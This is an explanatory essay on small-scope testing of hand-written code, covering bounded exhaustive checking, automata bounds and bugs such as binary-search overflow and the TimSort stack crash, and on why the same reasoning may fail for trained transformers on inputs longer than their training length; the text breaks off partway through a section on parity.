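# Why small-scope reasoning works for human-written code but may fail for learned networks

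## What do tests on small inputs claim about large ones?

In small-scope reasoning, an engineer runs a program on every possible input up to some small size and, if there are no errors, concludes that the program is probably correct on larger inputs too. The practice comes from ordinary software, which people write instruction by instruction. The same conclusion may not follow for neural networks, which get their behaviour from training on examples.

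A sorting routine accepts lists of any length, so there are infinitely many possible inputs and we can test only finitely many. The same is true of a network that adds two numbers digit by digit, since numbers can always have more digits. Anyone who trusts the routine or the network after testing it must therefore assume some connection between how it behaves on the tested inputs and how it behaves on the rest.

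Small-scope reasoning relies on the small-scope hypothesis, which comes from Daniel Jackson, the designer of Alloy, a language for describing software designs that comes with a tool for finding flaws in them. In *Alloy* (2019), Jackson states it as the claim that small counterexamples are enough to demonstrate most bugs. The idea is that flaws arise when a design mishandles some shape in its data, such as two equal items side by side, a tree node with only one child, or a loop in a network of machines. Small instances already contain most of these shapes, and a shape that causes trouble inside a large structure should cause the same trouble on its own.

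### Checking every small case

To use the hypothesis, an engineer picks a scope, a limit on input size, and checks every case within it. This is called bounded exhaustive checking. In Alloy, a scope limits the number of elements of each type, so a scope of five covers designs with up to five network nodes, five packets and five identifiers. For a program that takes lists, the natural scope is a maximum length.

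Testing a sorting routine at a scope of three with the values 1, 2 and 3 means running it on 39 lists: 3 of length one, 9 of length two and 27 of length three. If the routine works only by comparing items with one another, it handles the list 10, 30, 20 the same way as 1, 3, 2. Three values are enough to produce every pattern of equal, smaller and larger that three items can form. So if such a routine sorts all 39 lists correctly, it will correctly sort any list of up to three items, whatever the items are. The tests do not establish that it sorts longer lists correctly.

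The count grows quickly. With *k* values and lengths from 1 to *n*, the number of lists is

*k* + *k*² + … + *k*ⁿ = *k*(*k*ⁿ − 1)/(*k* − 1).

With three possible values, there are 88,572 lists at a scope of 10 and about 5.2 billion at a scope of 20. *smallcheck* (Runciman, 2008), the documentation of a Haskell testing library, describes the same rapid growth. The library tests all values up to a given depth, which is the number of layers of construction in a value. Often one small depth needs 10,000 to 100,000 tests, which finish quickly, while the next needs billions, which is too many to run.

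Alloy gets further than running cases one at a time by translating the question into a large logical formula and giving it to a satisfiability solver, a program that looks for true and false values that make a formula hold. At a scope of five, a single relation between two types has 25 possible links and so 2²⁵ possible values. A small design with five such relations has about 10³⁷ states, and Jackson notes that searching them at a billion per second would take many times the age of the universe. The solver can usually find a counterexample, or show that the scope contains none, after examining a tiny part of the space.

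*Software Assurance by Bounded Exhaustive Testing* (Coppit, Yang and colleagues, 2005) describes an experiment on Galileo, a tool for estimating the reliability of systems such as aircraft. Galileo's inputs are fault trees, diagrams of how the failures of parts combine into the failure of the whole. The researchers aimed for a scope of six events, one dependency constraint and one ordering constraint. They chose these bounds to include two small trees they already knew of whose meaning was in doubt. At first, the program that generated the trees stalled at three events. After splitting the description of a valid tree into two parts and recombining them later, the researchers generated more than 250,000 trees and ran Galileo on them.

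Coppit and colleagues also needed to know the right answer for each tree. They compared Galileo's answers with those of a second, slower solver, which they had built directly from a formal specification, and asked experts to work out the answer by hand wherever the two disagreed. The experts could do this only because the trees were small. The experiment exposed faults in Galileo, the specification and the slower solver. Coppit and colleagues call this a limited positive finding from one experiment, which seems right. It shows that small inputs can reveal faults in a fairly complex program, but not how many faults were left when the checking stopped.

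### Two inferences that are easy to confuse

The claim that small cases tell you about large ones can mean two things. The first, called the upward inference here, is that a failure on a small input implies failures on large inputs. For example, a sorting routine that drops repeated items turns the list 2, 2 into the list 2. An engineer who finds this witness (an input that shows the flaw) can expect the routine to drop items from long lists with repeats as well. So the flaw is worth fixing even if nobody will ever sort a list of two items.

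A clean result gives the upward inference nothing to work on, because there is no failure to carry upward. What a clean result needs is a step in the other direction: if the program fails on any input at all, however large, then it also fails on some input within the scope. Call this the downward inference. In symbols, with |*x*| for the size of an input *x* and *k* for the scope,

if some *x* fails, then some *x* with |*x*| ≤ *k* fails.

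Equivalently, the statement is that a program with no failures on inputs up to size *k* has no failures on inputs of any size, which is what the engineer wants to conclude.

Either inference can hold without the other. If a routine crashes on one-item lists but sorts all others correctly, the upward inference fails because longer lists are sorted correctly, while the downward inference holds because the only failure is on a small input. A second routine might sort any list of up to 100 items and return longer lists unchanged. The upward inference does no harm here because there are no small failures to generalize from, but the downward inference fails for every scope below 101. Testing this routine on lists of up to 10 items, for example, would find no failures.

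Runciman offers a piece of programmers' folk wisdom that if a program fails in any case, there is almost always a simple case in which it fails. He adds the corollary that a program that fails in no simple case almost never fails. The two statements would be equivalent without the "almost", but with it the corollary needs a further assumption, at least if both statements are about the share of programs that have a flaw.

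A program that passes tests on small inputs may still be flawed, and the chance of that depends on how often flaws show up on small inputs and on how common flaws were to begin with. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 programs are flawed and that 95% of the flawed ones fail on some small input. The tests catch 475 flawed programs and miss 25, so about 5% of the 525 programs that pass are flawed. If 900 of the 1,000 programs are flawed instead, the tests miss 45 and only 100 sound programs pass, so 31% of the programs that pass are flawed. In practice, estimates of both rates come from experience with a particular kind of program.

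Jackson supports the hypothesis with experience from many Alloy case studies, in which engineers ran the analysis at several scopes and found in retrospect that a small scope would have caught every bug they discovered. This is real support, but it leaves out any bug that appears only beyond the largest scope anyone tried. *Synthesizing Test Cases for Narrowing Specification Candidates* (2025) offers more recent but less direct support. It presents two algorithms that build sets of tests for telling rival specifications apart. On 28 problems with 16 candidate specifications each, widening the scope from 3 to 7 considerably increased running time without reducing the average number of tests, so a scope of 3 looked close to ideal. That result concerns the size of the test set, though, not the share of bugs found.

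Passing every test on small inputs does not prove that a program is correct on larger ones. Jackson (2002), in *Micromodels of Software*, an early draft of his book on Alloy, calls the tool a refuter rather than a prover. When it finds no counterexample, the claim may still be false, though a large enough scope usually makes that very unlikely. Lecture slides from the University of Washington describe this as "sound counterexamples but no proof", meaning that any failure the check does find is real.

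Practitioners mostly accept the hypothesis that small inputs reveal most bugs, though how small the inputs can be seems to depend on what the engineer is checking. In *Larger scope to make sure?*, a thread on the Alloy users' forum, a newcomer is surprised by the advice to use only 3 to 5 elements of each type. The reply is that such scopes usually suffice, but that checking sequences of steps over time often takes more, so the default there is 10. Some programmers reject the hypothesis outright. *Why not use smallcheck?* (2026), a post from a Haskell forum, calls Runciman's premise false, arguing that some practical programs change their method once the input passes a certain size.

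*Automated Verification of Monotonic Data Structure Traversals in C* (2025) starts from the intuition that a five-line routine for deleting an item from a linked list could hardly be right for every input up to size 1007 and wrong at 1008. Its stronger, long-term aim is to define a class of programs by their form alone, such that any program in the class is correct on all inputs exactly when it is correct on all inputs of one certain size. For that class, small-scope checking would amount to proof. Read literally, the aim requires both inferences, because a failure at any smaller or larger size would have to reappear at the chosen size.

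### What a trained network is

A neural network is a long calculation, mostly multiplications and additions, whose result depends on many numbers called weights. Training sets the weights automatically. It usually starts from random values, then many times over runs the network on examples with known answers and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The training examples are finite in number, so one of them is the longest, and training never corrects the network on anything longer.

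The design behind current language models is the transformer. It takes in a sequence of symbols, known as tokens, and represents each one as a list of numbers, usually with some information about its position in the sequence. A fixed stack of layers then revises these lists. In every layer each position gathers information from other positions through a step called attention. Position *i* gives every position *j* that it can draw on a score *s*ᵢⱼ, which depends on the two lists and on the weights. The layer turns the scores into shares that add up to one,

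*a*ᵢⱼ = exp(*s*ᵢⱼ) / Σₘ exp(*s*ᵢₘ),

and position *i* receives the average of what the other positions supply, each weighted by its share. A further calculation then changes each position's list separately. After the last layer the network produces its output from the final lists.

A transformer applies the human-written arithmetic above in the same way to a sequence of 5 tokens as to one of 5,000, with the same weights and the same number of layers. But that arithmetic is general-purpose, and the weights determine how the network sorts or adds. Two sets of weights in the same transformer can implement very different methods. One might implement a uniform procedure, whose instructions are the same for inputs of every size, while the other implements a size-specific method, which is used only for some input sizes or works only for some. If both are right on every list of up to 20 items, no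 check at a scope of 20 or less can distinguish them.

A network shows length generalization when it behaves correctly on inputs longer than any it saw in training. A network that trained on lists of up to 20 items and sorts lists of 50 has generalized in length, at least up to 50. Bounded exhaustive checking is feasible for a network if the task uses few symbols. For example, a small transformer can easily be tested on all 88,572 sequences of one to ten items over three symbols. For a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, exhaustive checking is already impractical at length three, where there are 125 trillion sequences.

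Even where the check is feasible, a clean result may mean less than it does for code. Training pushes the weights toward right answers on inputs of the training lengths, so successful training should produce a clean record at those lengths whatever method the network has learned. Similarly, the 39 short lists would not reassure an engineer much if the programmer had kept adjusting the code until exactly those lists came out right. We also lack comparable experience with networks, because Jackson's case studies concern designs that people wrote, and flaws in trained weights may show up on small instances at a different rate.

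Researchers can sometimes look inside a network to see how it produces its answers. A circuit is the part of a network's computation that accounts for its behaviour on a given task. One well-known kind finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. To locate a circuit, researchers disable or alter parts of the network and see which changes disturb the behaviour. In some cases they can write the network's method as a program in a language such as RASP, whose operations mirror those of a transformer. Circuits give evidence about the method that input–output tests cannot, but researchers also find them by running the network on particular inputs, so a circuit that explains every answer up to length 20 may not be the one the network uses at length 200.

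The case for trusting short tests depends on whether a system that fails on some long input must also fail on some short one. What must be true of a system for this to hold, and is it true of trained networks?

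## Why does a small input usually expose a bug in hand-written code?

The downward inference holds for a system if every failure on an input larger than the scope comes with a failure on some smaller input. An engineer can then start from any failing input larger than the scope and keep moving to smaller failing inputs. Because sizes are whole numbers, this can't continue forever, so it must reach a failing input within the scope.

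A small input usually exposes a bug in hand-written code because the programmer writes one short piece of code to handle inputs of every size. This is the uniformity argument for small-scope checking. A loop over a million items has the same few lines as a loop over three, run more times. A mistake must be in the part that runs before the loop starts, the part that repeats, or the condition that ends it, and a short list exercises nearly all of this. The same goes for recursion, where a routine calls itself on smaller pieces of the input, since every call runs the same code.

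### A loop that stops one item early

The routine below should return the largest item in a list *x* of *n* items. It keeps the largest item so far in `best` and compares each later item with it.

```
best = x[1]
for i = 2 to n − 1:
    if x[i] > best: best = x[i]
return best
```

The programmer wrote *n* − 1 where the loop should run to *n*, so the loop never reaches the last item. On the list 5, 3, 9, 4, 12, the routine returns 9 instead of 12. On most lists it still returns the right answer, because the largest value appears before the last position. It is also correct on a one-item list, since `best` starts as that item. The routine fails exactly when the list has at least two items and the last is strictly larger than all the others.

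In a failing list, the last item is larger than all the others, so deleting any other item leaves a shorter list that also fails, as long as at least two items remain. For example, the list 5, 3, 9, 4, 12 shrinks to 5, 9, 12 and then to 5, 12. Every failing list shrinks in this way to its first and last items. The routine only compares items with one another, so it handles 5, 12 just as it handles 0, 1.

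Checking at a scope of two with the values 0 and 1 means running the routine on six lists: [0], [1], [0,0], [0,1], [1,0] and [1,1]. It returns the first item each time, which is right for five lists and wrong for [0,1], so these tests expose the flaw in the loop without testing longer lists.

Short lists also expose the flaw more often than long ones. If *n* different items come in random order, the last is the largest in one case out of *n*, so a random list of two items exposes the flaw half the time and a random list of 100 items exposes it 1% of the time. Of the 1,024 possible lists of ten 0s and 1s, only one exposes it.

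Some testing tools run a program on random inputs and, when one fails, automatically delete items from it to look for a smaller input that still fails, a step known as shrinking. In *Evaluating Shrinking (Experience Report)*, Keles, Miao and Lampropoulos compared three such tools for Haskell, judging each by how close its final input came to the smallest failing input, which they found by exhaustive search. The tools are meant to make failures readable for programmers, but they would be of little use if failing inputs could not usually be made smaller and still fail.

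Deletion works on this loop because the loop treats every item after the first the same way and doesn't count how many it has seen. If the programmer had instead made the loop stop at item 1,000, the code would be just as short, but it would fail only on lists whose largest item comes after position 1,000. A failing list then could not be shrunk below 1,001 items.

### Machines with a fixed amount of memory

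For one class of programs the uniformity argument becomes a theorem with an exact scope. A finite automaton is a machine that reads a word one symbol at a time and is always in one of a fixed number of states. Its current state and the next symbol determine its next state, and it accepts the word if it finishes in one of certain states. If two automata with *m* and *n* states differ on any word at all, they differ on some word of length at most

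*m* + *n* − 2.

The same deletion step gives a slightly weaker bound. As both machines read the shortest word on which they differ, they pass through a sequence of state pairs, one before the first symbol and one after each symbol. If a pair repeated, deleting the symbols between its two occurrences would leave both machines finishing in the same states, so they would also differ on a shorter word. Therefore no pair repeats, and since there are only *mn* pairs, the word has at most *mn* − 1 symbols.

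We can lower the bound to *m* + *n* − 2 by pooling the states of both machines, splitting them into accepting and non-accepting groups, and refining those groups in stages. After stage *k*, two states share a group only if every continuation of up to *k* symbols is accepted from both or from neither. Once a stage splits no group, no later stage will. The pool starts with two groups and can end with at most *m* + *n*, so at most *m* + *n* − 2 stages can split a group. If the two starting states still share a group after that, they always will. No smaller bound works for all pairs. For example, a one-state machine that accepts everything and an *n*-state machine that accepts exactly the words of fewer than *n* − 1 symbols first disagree at length *n* − 1.

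This reasoning applies to the faulty loop if the lists contain only 0s and 1s and the question is whether the routine returns 1. A correct routine needs two states, depending on whether a 1 has appeared yet. The faulty one needs four: nothing read so far, only 0s so far, a 1 in the last position that the loop has not counted, and a 1 that it has counted. The bound is 2 + 4 − 2 = 4. An engineer who knew only that the routine had at most four states could check the 31 lists of up to four items, including the empty list, and finding no errors would prove the routine correct for all lists of 0s and 1s.

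The proof would also cover lists of other numbers, as long as the routine returns the largest item from some fixed set of positions. If such a routine returns too small a number on some list, replacing each item equal to the true largest with 1 and every other item with 0 gives a list on which it returns 0 instead of 1.

The version that stops at item 1,000 has to count that far, which takes 1,002 states. The bound for comparing it with the correct routine is therefore also 1,002, one more than the length of the shortest witness (a thousand 0s and then a 1). The bound depends on the number of states, not on the length of the code. Changing 1,000 to 10,000 adds one character to the code but makes the necessary scope about ten times as large. Short code therefore keeps the scope small only if the numbers in it are also small.

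### Programs in general

No method can compute a sufficient scope for every program, because such a method would let us determine whether any program M ever stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can do this for all programs. Given M, we could write a sorting routine that first runs M for as many steps as the list has items. It then sorts the list properly if M is still running and returns it unchanged if M has stopped. This routine always finishes, and it is right on lists of every length exactly when M runs forever. Testing it on every ordering of items within the scope the method gives would therefore show whether M ever stops.

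The routine in this argument is short, applies the same instructions to every list and need not contain any large number. Even so, its bug may appear only on very long lists. One Turing machine, a simple model of a computer, has five states and stops after 47,176,870 steps. With that machine as M, the routine would correctly sort every list of up to 47,176,869 items. Programmers have no reason to write such routines, so this does not count much against small-scope checking in practice. But it shows that applying the same instructions to every input does not by itself guarantee that a small input will expose a bug.

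The problem exists even in much weaker languages, such as Horn programs, which are lists of if–then rules without negation. *On the Small-Scope Hypothesis for Testing Answer-Set Programs* (Oetsch, Prischink and colleagues, 2012) proves that no algorithm can decide, for a given Horn program and scope, whether passing every test within the scope implies that the program is correct, even if another Horn program defines the correct output. The proof relies on an earlier result that no algorithm can decide whether two Horn programs always produce the same output.

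Some classes between automata and general programs have a known sufficient scope. Momtahan's *Towards A Small Model Theorem for Alloy* outlines a theorem that gives a threshold scope on certain types for some of the formulas that Alloy checks. If no counterexample to such a formula exists at the threshold, none exists at all. The theorem is meant for designs that are data-independent in some type, which roughly means that they store and pass on values of that type without depending on what the values are. A protocol that forwards messages without reading them is an example.

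For everything else, the tester has to assume that the downward inference holds for a particular program and a particular scope *k*. Marie-Claude Gaudel and colleagues named this assumption the regularity hypothesis in their theory of testing from formal specifications. Their theory also has a uniformity hypothesis, which differs from the uniformity argument above. It assumes that one value from a class can stand for the whole class, as the list 1, 3, 2 stood for 10, 30, 20 earlier. Stating the regularity hypothesis explicitly lets others dispute it. For example, a colleague who knows that the program changes its method at 32 items will reject it for *k* = 10.

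### How many faults do small scopes catch?

Marinov, Andoni and colleagues measured this in *An Evaluation of Exhaustive Testing for Data Structures* by putting faults into working code. Their study expands one that Andoni, Daniliuc, Khurshid and Marinov published in 2002. They took ten Java data structures, such as linked lists, search trees and heaps, and used a tool to produce altered versions of each. The tool made one or more small changes to the code, such as replacing < with <=, one variable with another of the same type, or one method call with another. This gave between 205 and 297 altered versions of each structure, 2,595 in all.

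A second tool, Korat, then generated every valid input up to a given scope, keeping one from each group of inputs that differ only in which object plays which part. For a search tree at a scope of three, this gives 15 trees, and deleting each of three possible items from each tree makes 45 tests. A test counted as detecting a fault if the altered version gave a different result from the original, broke the structure's rules, ran out of memory or took far longer than the original.

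| Data structure | Altered versions | Scope | Tests | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linked list | 244 | 7 | 58,175 | 99.6% |
| Search tree | 272 | 7 | 41,300 | 99.3% |
| Sorted list | 231 | 7 | 1,047,608 | 97.4% |
| Binomial heap | 292 | 7 | 2,577,984 | 96.9% |
| Heap in an array | 274 | 7 | 1,175,620 | 96.7% |
| Disjoint sets | 243 | 5 | 1,246,380 | 95.1% |
| Name tree | 205 | 5 | 417,878 | 93.7% |
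| Hash set | 244 | 7 | 54,844 | 92.2% |
| Red-black tree | 293 | 7 | 12,754 | 89.8% |
| Fibonacci heap | 297 | 5 | 941,058 | 88.9% |

These percentages probably understate how well the tests did, because some changes to a program's text don't affect its behaviour, so no test could detect them. Marinov and colleagues inspected some of the undetected versions of the Fibonacci heap and found that all of them were equivalent to the original. They could not determine whether every undetected version of the red-black tree was equivalent, but tests with a scope of eight did not detect those versions either.

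For most of the structures, detection had almost levelled off by the last scope. For the heap in an array, increasing the scope from six to seven multiplied the number of tests by ten and caught one more of the 274 altered versions. The Fibonacci heap is an exception, with detection rising from 81.5% at a scope of four to 88.9% at five. Five is the largest scope Marinov and colleagues report for it, so it is hard to say how many more faults a scope of six would have caught.

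Marinov and colleagues also compared the complete set of tests at one scope with an equally large random sample of tests from the next scope up. The random sample detected fewer faults for five of the ten structures, the same number for three, and more for two (the Fibonacci heap and the name tree). In this study, smaller inputs were therefore better on balance, though not for every structure.

One of the faults shows why a scope must be large enough for a loop to repeat. When the search tree deletes a node with two children, a loop walks down a chain of nodes to find a replacement. In the altered version, the loop body keeps returning to the same node near the top of the chain. The two versions behave identically if the loop runs at most once, but if it needs a second pass, the altered version never stops. Tests that execute every line of the program can therefore miss the fault. Marinov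 and colleagues say the smallest tree that reveals it has five nodes, though the code they print appears to need six (the node to delete, its right child and a chain of four on the left). Six would also fit their finding that, for this structure, a scope of five covers every line but some faults go undetected until a scope of six.

Oetsch and colleagues later ran a similar experiment on logic programs from a competition, with twenty kinds of alteration, and found that a rather small scope was often enough to catch every altered program. *The Output-Space Hypothesis* (2026) reports a similar result for tensor programs, which calculate large arrays of numbers. A tensor program usually computes each entry of its output by the same formula, so a bug in the formula should show up at every entry. Of 226 bugs that a tool found by checking entries one at a time, 213 were present at every entry sampled.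 The rarest appeared at about one entry in a thousand. These bugs are uniform across positions in the output rather than across input sizes, but the reason is the same.

All of this evidence concerns faults in code that was already mostly uniform. The seeded faults are slips in existing lines, the kind of mistake that a small input should expose under the uniformity argument. A tool that swaps operators and variables will seldom produce a routine that works up to some large size and then breaks, so the best evidence about that kind of failure comes from real cases.

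### Bugs that small inputs miss

Binary search looks up an item in a sorted array by repeatedly halving the range where the item could be. It keeps the lowest and highest possible positions in `low` and `high` and next checks the middle, `(low + high) / 2`. In Java and many other languages, the ordinary integer type cannot hold a number above 2³¹ − 1, about 2.1 billion, and a larger sum wraps round to a negative number. In an array of *n* items, `low + high` can reach 2(*n* − 1), which passes the limit once *n* exceeds 2³⁰, or roughly a billion. If both positions are 2³⁰, for example, the sum wraps to −2³¹ and the computed middle is −2³⁰. Java stops with an error when the program tries to read an item at that negative position.

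Bloch (2006) reports in *Extra, Extra* that Jon Bentley tested a binary search with this flaw and proved it correct in his book *Programming Pearls*, and that the flaw went unnoticed for two decades. Bloch had written the same flaw into Java's standard library, where it remained for about nine years until it broke someone's program. The fix is to compute the middle as `low + (high − low) / 2`, which never exceeds `high`. Mergesort and other methods that split a range in half have the same problem.

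The routine's code is uniform and contains no large number. The constant 2³¹ − 1 comes from the language's definition of an integer. Bentley's proof assumed unlimited integers, so it held for a slightly different program. An engineer who knows about the limit can expose the bug without a billion items, because the same routine rewritten with 8-bit integers, which stop at 127, fails on an array of 65 items.

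The TimSort crash involved a sorting method that Tim Peters designed for Python in 2002 and Java later adopted. TimSort divides a list into runs, which are stretches already in order, and merges neighbouring runs as it goes. It keeps the lengths of the runs still waiting to be merged on a stack, a pile that grows and shrinks at the top. The designers wanted each run to be longer than the two above it combined. Run lengths would then grow at least as fast as the Fibonacci numbers from the top of the stack to the bottom, so even a huge array would need only a few dozen entries. Java reserved a fixed number of slots on that basis.

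The code did not always keep to this rule. *On the Worst-Case Complexity of TimSort* (Auger, Jugé and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which the stack holds runs of 92, 28, 20, 6 and 4 items, from bottom to top, and a run of 8 is added. The routine merges the 6 and the 4, leaving 92, 28, 20, 10 and 8, then checks the top three runs, finds that 20 is more than 10 + 8, and stops. But 28 is less than 20 + 10, so the rule fails one level further down, which the code does not check. If this happens often enough, the runs on the stack are shorter than planned, more of them fit into the array, and the stack can run out of slots.

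Researchers discovered this while trying to prove the Java version correct. *TimSort fails with ArrayIndexOutOfBoundsException on worst case long arrays*, a bug report to OpenJDK, the project that maintains Java, includes a program that builds an array of 67,108,864 items that triggers the bug. Sorting it requires a 41st slot, but there are only 40, so the program crashes. According to the report, an earlier fix that added slots for smaller arrays did not go far enough.

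Python's developers fixed the method by making it check one run further down the stack. Java's developers kept the method and raised the stack size from 40 to 49. Auger and colleagues then found that 49 was still too small, because the calculation behind it relied on a lemma with an error in its proof, and they constructed an array that needs a stack size of 50. OpenJDK made a further fix in version 11.0.1, according to its *Execution error in Java's Timsort*.

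Deleting items from the array of 67 million does not produce a small failing array, because the crash needs 41 unmerged runs on the stack at once and a short array cannot supply them. Setting the scope beyond the constant is also impractical, since nobody can check every array of that length and even a single test can be difficult to run. According to OpenJDK's *java/util/Arrays/TimSortStackSize2.java fails with OOM* (2024), the test that guards against the crash failed because it ran out of memory.

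Sorting libraries also use a separate method for short arrays, because simple methods are faster on a few items. Java's TimSort, which Bloch adapted from Peters's version, sorts an array of fewer than 32 items by insertion, placing the items one by one among those already in order, and does no merging. An engineer could test Java's sort on all 2,046 lists of one to ten 0s and 1s without running any of the merging code, so passing those tests would be evidence only about the insertion sort.

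Java's merging code stops with an error if it detects that the caller's rule for comparing items contradicts itself, for instance by putting *x* before *y* and also *y* before *x*. A user who had written a faulty rule of this kind complained to OpenJDK that it never caused the error on lists of fewer than 32 items and caused it only for some arrangements of longer ones. The user's program did not produce such an arrangement until it was in real use. OpenJDK closed the complaint as one that it would not fix.

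### Size constants

In each of these cases, the same code ran at every input size, and the failure depended on a threshold: the largest representable integer, the number of slots, or the length at which one method takes over from another. Small inputs remain good evidence about larger ones when no such threshold lies between them, and an engineer who finds a threshold can account for it.

Java's TimSort is a good example because its thresholds are written in the code. It does no merging on arrays of fewer than 32 items. It switches to a faster way of merging, called galloping, only after one run has supplied the next item several times in a row. The required number starts at seven, then rises for random data and falls for highly ordered data. The stack has 5 slots for arrays under 120 items, 10 under 1,542, 24 under 119,151 and 49 for larger arrays. A check that stays on one side of any of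 these thresholds may miss bugs on the other side. If the threshold is small, the engineer can set the scope beyond it. If it is large, it may be possible to lower it in a copy of the program and check that copy instead. With the threshold of 32 cut to 4, lists of eight items would already reach the merging code. The code includes a comment that anyone who lowers this threshold must also recalculate the number of stack slots.

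Programmers can overlook or misjudge a constant even when it is readable. Bentley and Bloch were both experts, and both overlooked the largest integer, probably because it belongs to the language and not to the routine. The slot counts in TimSort were visible and commented, yet getting them right took several attempts. Small-scope checking therefore relies on the fairly modest claim that hand-written code usually has few size constants, that most of them can be found by reading, and that most bugs have nothing to do with them.

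The inference from small inputs to large ones relies on the code being short and uniform, with few constants. Human-written code tends to be like this because people avoid writing 50 cases when one loop will do, and because other people have to be able to read it. But a programmer could write a separate case for every list length from 1 to 50, and then tests at length 10 would reveal nothing about length 11. If a code generator produced a single clean loop, small-scope checking would work on it as well as on hand-written code.

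A trained network's fixed weights resemble code that stays the same for every input size, but no one can read through them to find the equivalent of a hard-coded size threshold such as 32. Finite automata have a bound on how long an input must be to expose a bug, but similar bounds have been proved only for restricted kinds of transformers. The way a network rounds its numbers can also create a limit comparable to Java's largest integer.

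## Where can a network's treatment of long and short inputs diverge?

In form, a neural network is as uniform as the loop that finds the largest item in a list. A transformer uses the same weights at every position. A recurrent network, an older design that reads its input one symbol at a time, keeps a list of numbers called its state and updates it by one fixed rule,

*h*ₜ = *g*(*h*ₜ₋₁, *x*ₜ),

where *x*ₜ is the symbol at step *t* and *h*ₜ is the state after that step. The rule *g* contains the weights and does not change with *t*, so the network is a loop with a learned body.

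A recurrent network on a real computer is technically a finite automaton, because its state consists of numbers with finitely many digits. A state of ten 32-bit numbers has at most 2³²⁰ possible values. The theorem about automata then guarantees that comparing the network with a two-state machine on all inputs up to length 2³²⁰ would show whether they always agree. That length is about 10⁹⁶, so the guarantee has no practical use.

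A network uses the same weights for long and short inputs, but a longer input has new positions, may need more steps, spreads each average over more items, and gives small errors more time to add up. It may also be longer than any input the network trained on.

### Positions beyond the training length

Attention scores depend on the contents of two positions, so moving an item would not change its score unless the designer added information about order. Many earlier models did this with a table of learned position vectors, one for each position, which the network adds to the vectors that represent the tokens. *The Curious Case of Absolute Position Embeddings* (2022) lists BERT, GPT-2, GPT-3 and OPT among the models that use such a table.

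Singh, Mishra and Raut (2026), in *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize*, show what happens beyond the trained part of the table. They trained a one-layer transformer with a single attention head (one set of scores and shares) to copy the token a fixed number of places before the last one. With an offset of one, the right answer for 7, 2, 9, 4 is 9. The training sequences had 8 to 16 tokens, drawn from 20 possible ones. The network was always right at those lengths, but on sequences of 20 to 48 tokens it was right only about 7% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing.

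If training sequences have at most 16 tokens, the vectors for positions 17 and above have no effect on the training error, so training never moves them toward anything useful. They keep their random starting values, or shrink toward zero if training uses weight decay, which makes every weight slightly smaller at each step. Singh and colleagues tried stretching the trained part of the table, reusing its last vector and rescaling the position numbers, but accuracy stayed at chance.

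They also trained a network with two layers and four heads to copy a whole sequence shifted by three places. At length 48 its accuracy was 37%. It was right at the positions it had trained on, a third of the sequence, and near chance at the rest.

This limit resembles a visible constant in code, like the number of slots in TimSort's stack. The developers know the length of the longest training sequence, so a tester can try a few inputs just beyond it. A few are enough because almost every longer input exposes the failure.

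Newer models mostly handle positions differently, and the field has settled on rotary positions, according to *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings* (Gelberg, Eguchi and colleagues, 2025). Before comparing two positions, the network splits each one's list of numbers into pairs and rotates every pair by an angle proportional to the position. Rotating both lists by the same extra angle leaves the comparison unchanged, so for given contents the score depends only on the distance between the two positions. A head that learns to look three places back at length 16 will also look three places back at length 48. With rotary positions, Singh and colleagues' one-layer network picked the right offset in every run at every length they tested.

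Even with rotary positions, training covers only a limited range of distances. The pairs turn at different speeds, and in a common setup with 64 numbers per list, the slowest pair turns by about 0.0076 degrees per position. If the training sequences have 2,048 tokens, that pair never turns by more than about 16 degrees in training, but on a sequence of 8,192 tokens it can turn by about 63 degrees. The rest of the network was never trained on angles that large for this pair.

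Developers can slow the slowest pairs so that the angles stay within the trained range. Gelberg and colleagues tested one popular method for this, YaRN, on texts up to twice the training length without further training. The model's perplexity, an average measure of how well it predicts the next token, stayed constant. But the model could not retrieve information placed far back in the text, and it performed much like a model given only as much text as it had trained on. Gelberg and colleagues explain that heads that search by content rely mostly on the slow pairs, so slowing these pairs shifts the heads' attention among distant tokens. A tester who looks only at perplexity could miss this failure, even if they know the training length.

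Gelberg and colleagues propose removing position information after training and then briefly retraining the model at its original length. They report that models with up to 7 billion weights then handle much longer sequences. *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* (2023) had already found that small transformers with no position information generalized to longer inputs at least as well as those with the best explicit scheme. In that study, rotary positions did about as badly as absolute ones, which seems to conflict with Singh and colleagues' result. This is probably because copying from a fixed offset needs only what rotary positions carry over to longer inputs, while other tasks need more.

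Developers can also raise the limit. *Randomized Positional Encodings Boost Length Generalization of Transformers* (2023) describes training on short sequences whose position numbers come from a much larger range, so that training covers high position numbers too. On one task, a network trained on sequences of up to 40 symbols reached strong accuracy on lengths from 41 to 500.

### More steps than layers

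The parity of a sequence of 0s and 1s is odd if the number of 1s is odd and even otherwise. The obvious method is to keep one bit of memory and flip it at every 1. The same procedure works for sequences of any length, and a recurrent network can carry it out because it runs one step per symbol. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so if each layer processed one symbol, a network with eight layers could handle only eight symbols.

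Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) show in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* that a transformer can reproduce an automaton's run on *T* symbols with far fewer than *T* layers, instead of working step by step. They call such a method a shortcut. Every finite automaton has a shortcut whose number of layers grows with the logarithm of *T*. The network combines neighbouring steps into pairs, then pairs into fours, and so on, so 1,000 steps take about ten rounds. Many automata have shortcuts with a fixed number of layers.

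Parity, whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even, needs only one layer. Attention weights all positions so far equally, which gives the fraction of 1s. Combined with the position, this fraction gives the number of 1s. The layer then processes each position separately, turning its count into "odd" or "even". For the sequence 1, 0, 1, 1, the counts are 1, 1, 2 and 3, so the answers are odd, odd, even and odd.

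The weak point is the conversion from count to answer. Odd and even alternate forever as the count grows, but that calculation uses a fixed number of simple units, each of which typically outputs max(0, *z*) for some weighted sum *z* of its inputs. Writing *z*₊ for max(0, *z*), Liu and colleagues' general construction builds a bump for each possible count *c* from four units:

ψ꜀(*x*) = 4[(*x* − *c* + ½)₊ − (*x* − *c* + ¼)₊ − (*x* − *c* − ¼)₊ + (*x* − *c* − ½)₊].

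The bump for count *c* equals 1 when *x* = *c* and 0 at every other whole number. Adding up the bumps for all odd counts gives 1 for odd counts and 0 for even ones. With bumps for every count from 0 to 40, the network needs 164 units and amounts to a lookup table with 41 entries. A count of 41 has no entry, so the sum is 0 and the network outputs "even".

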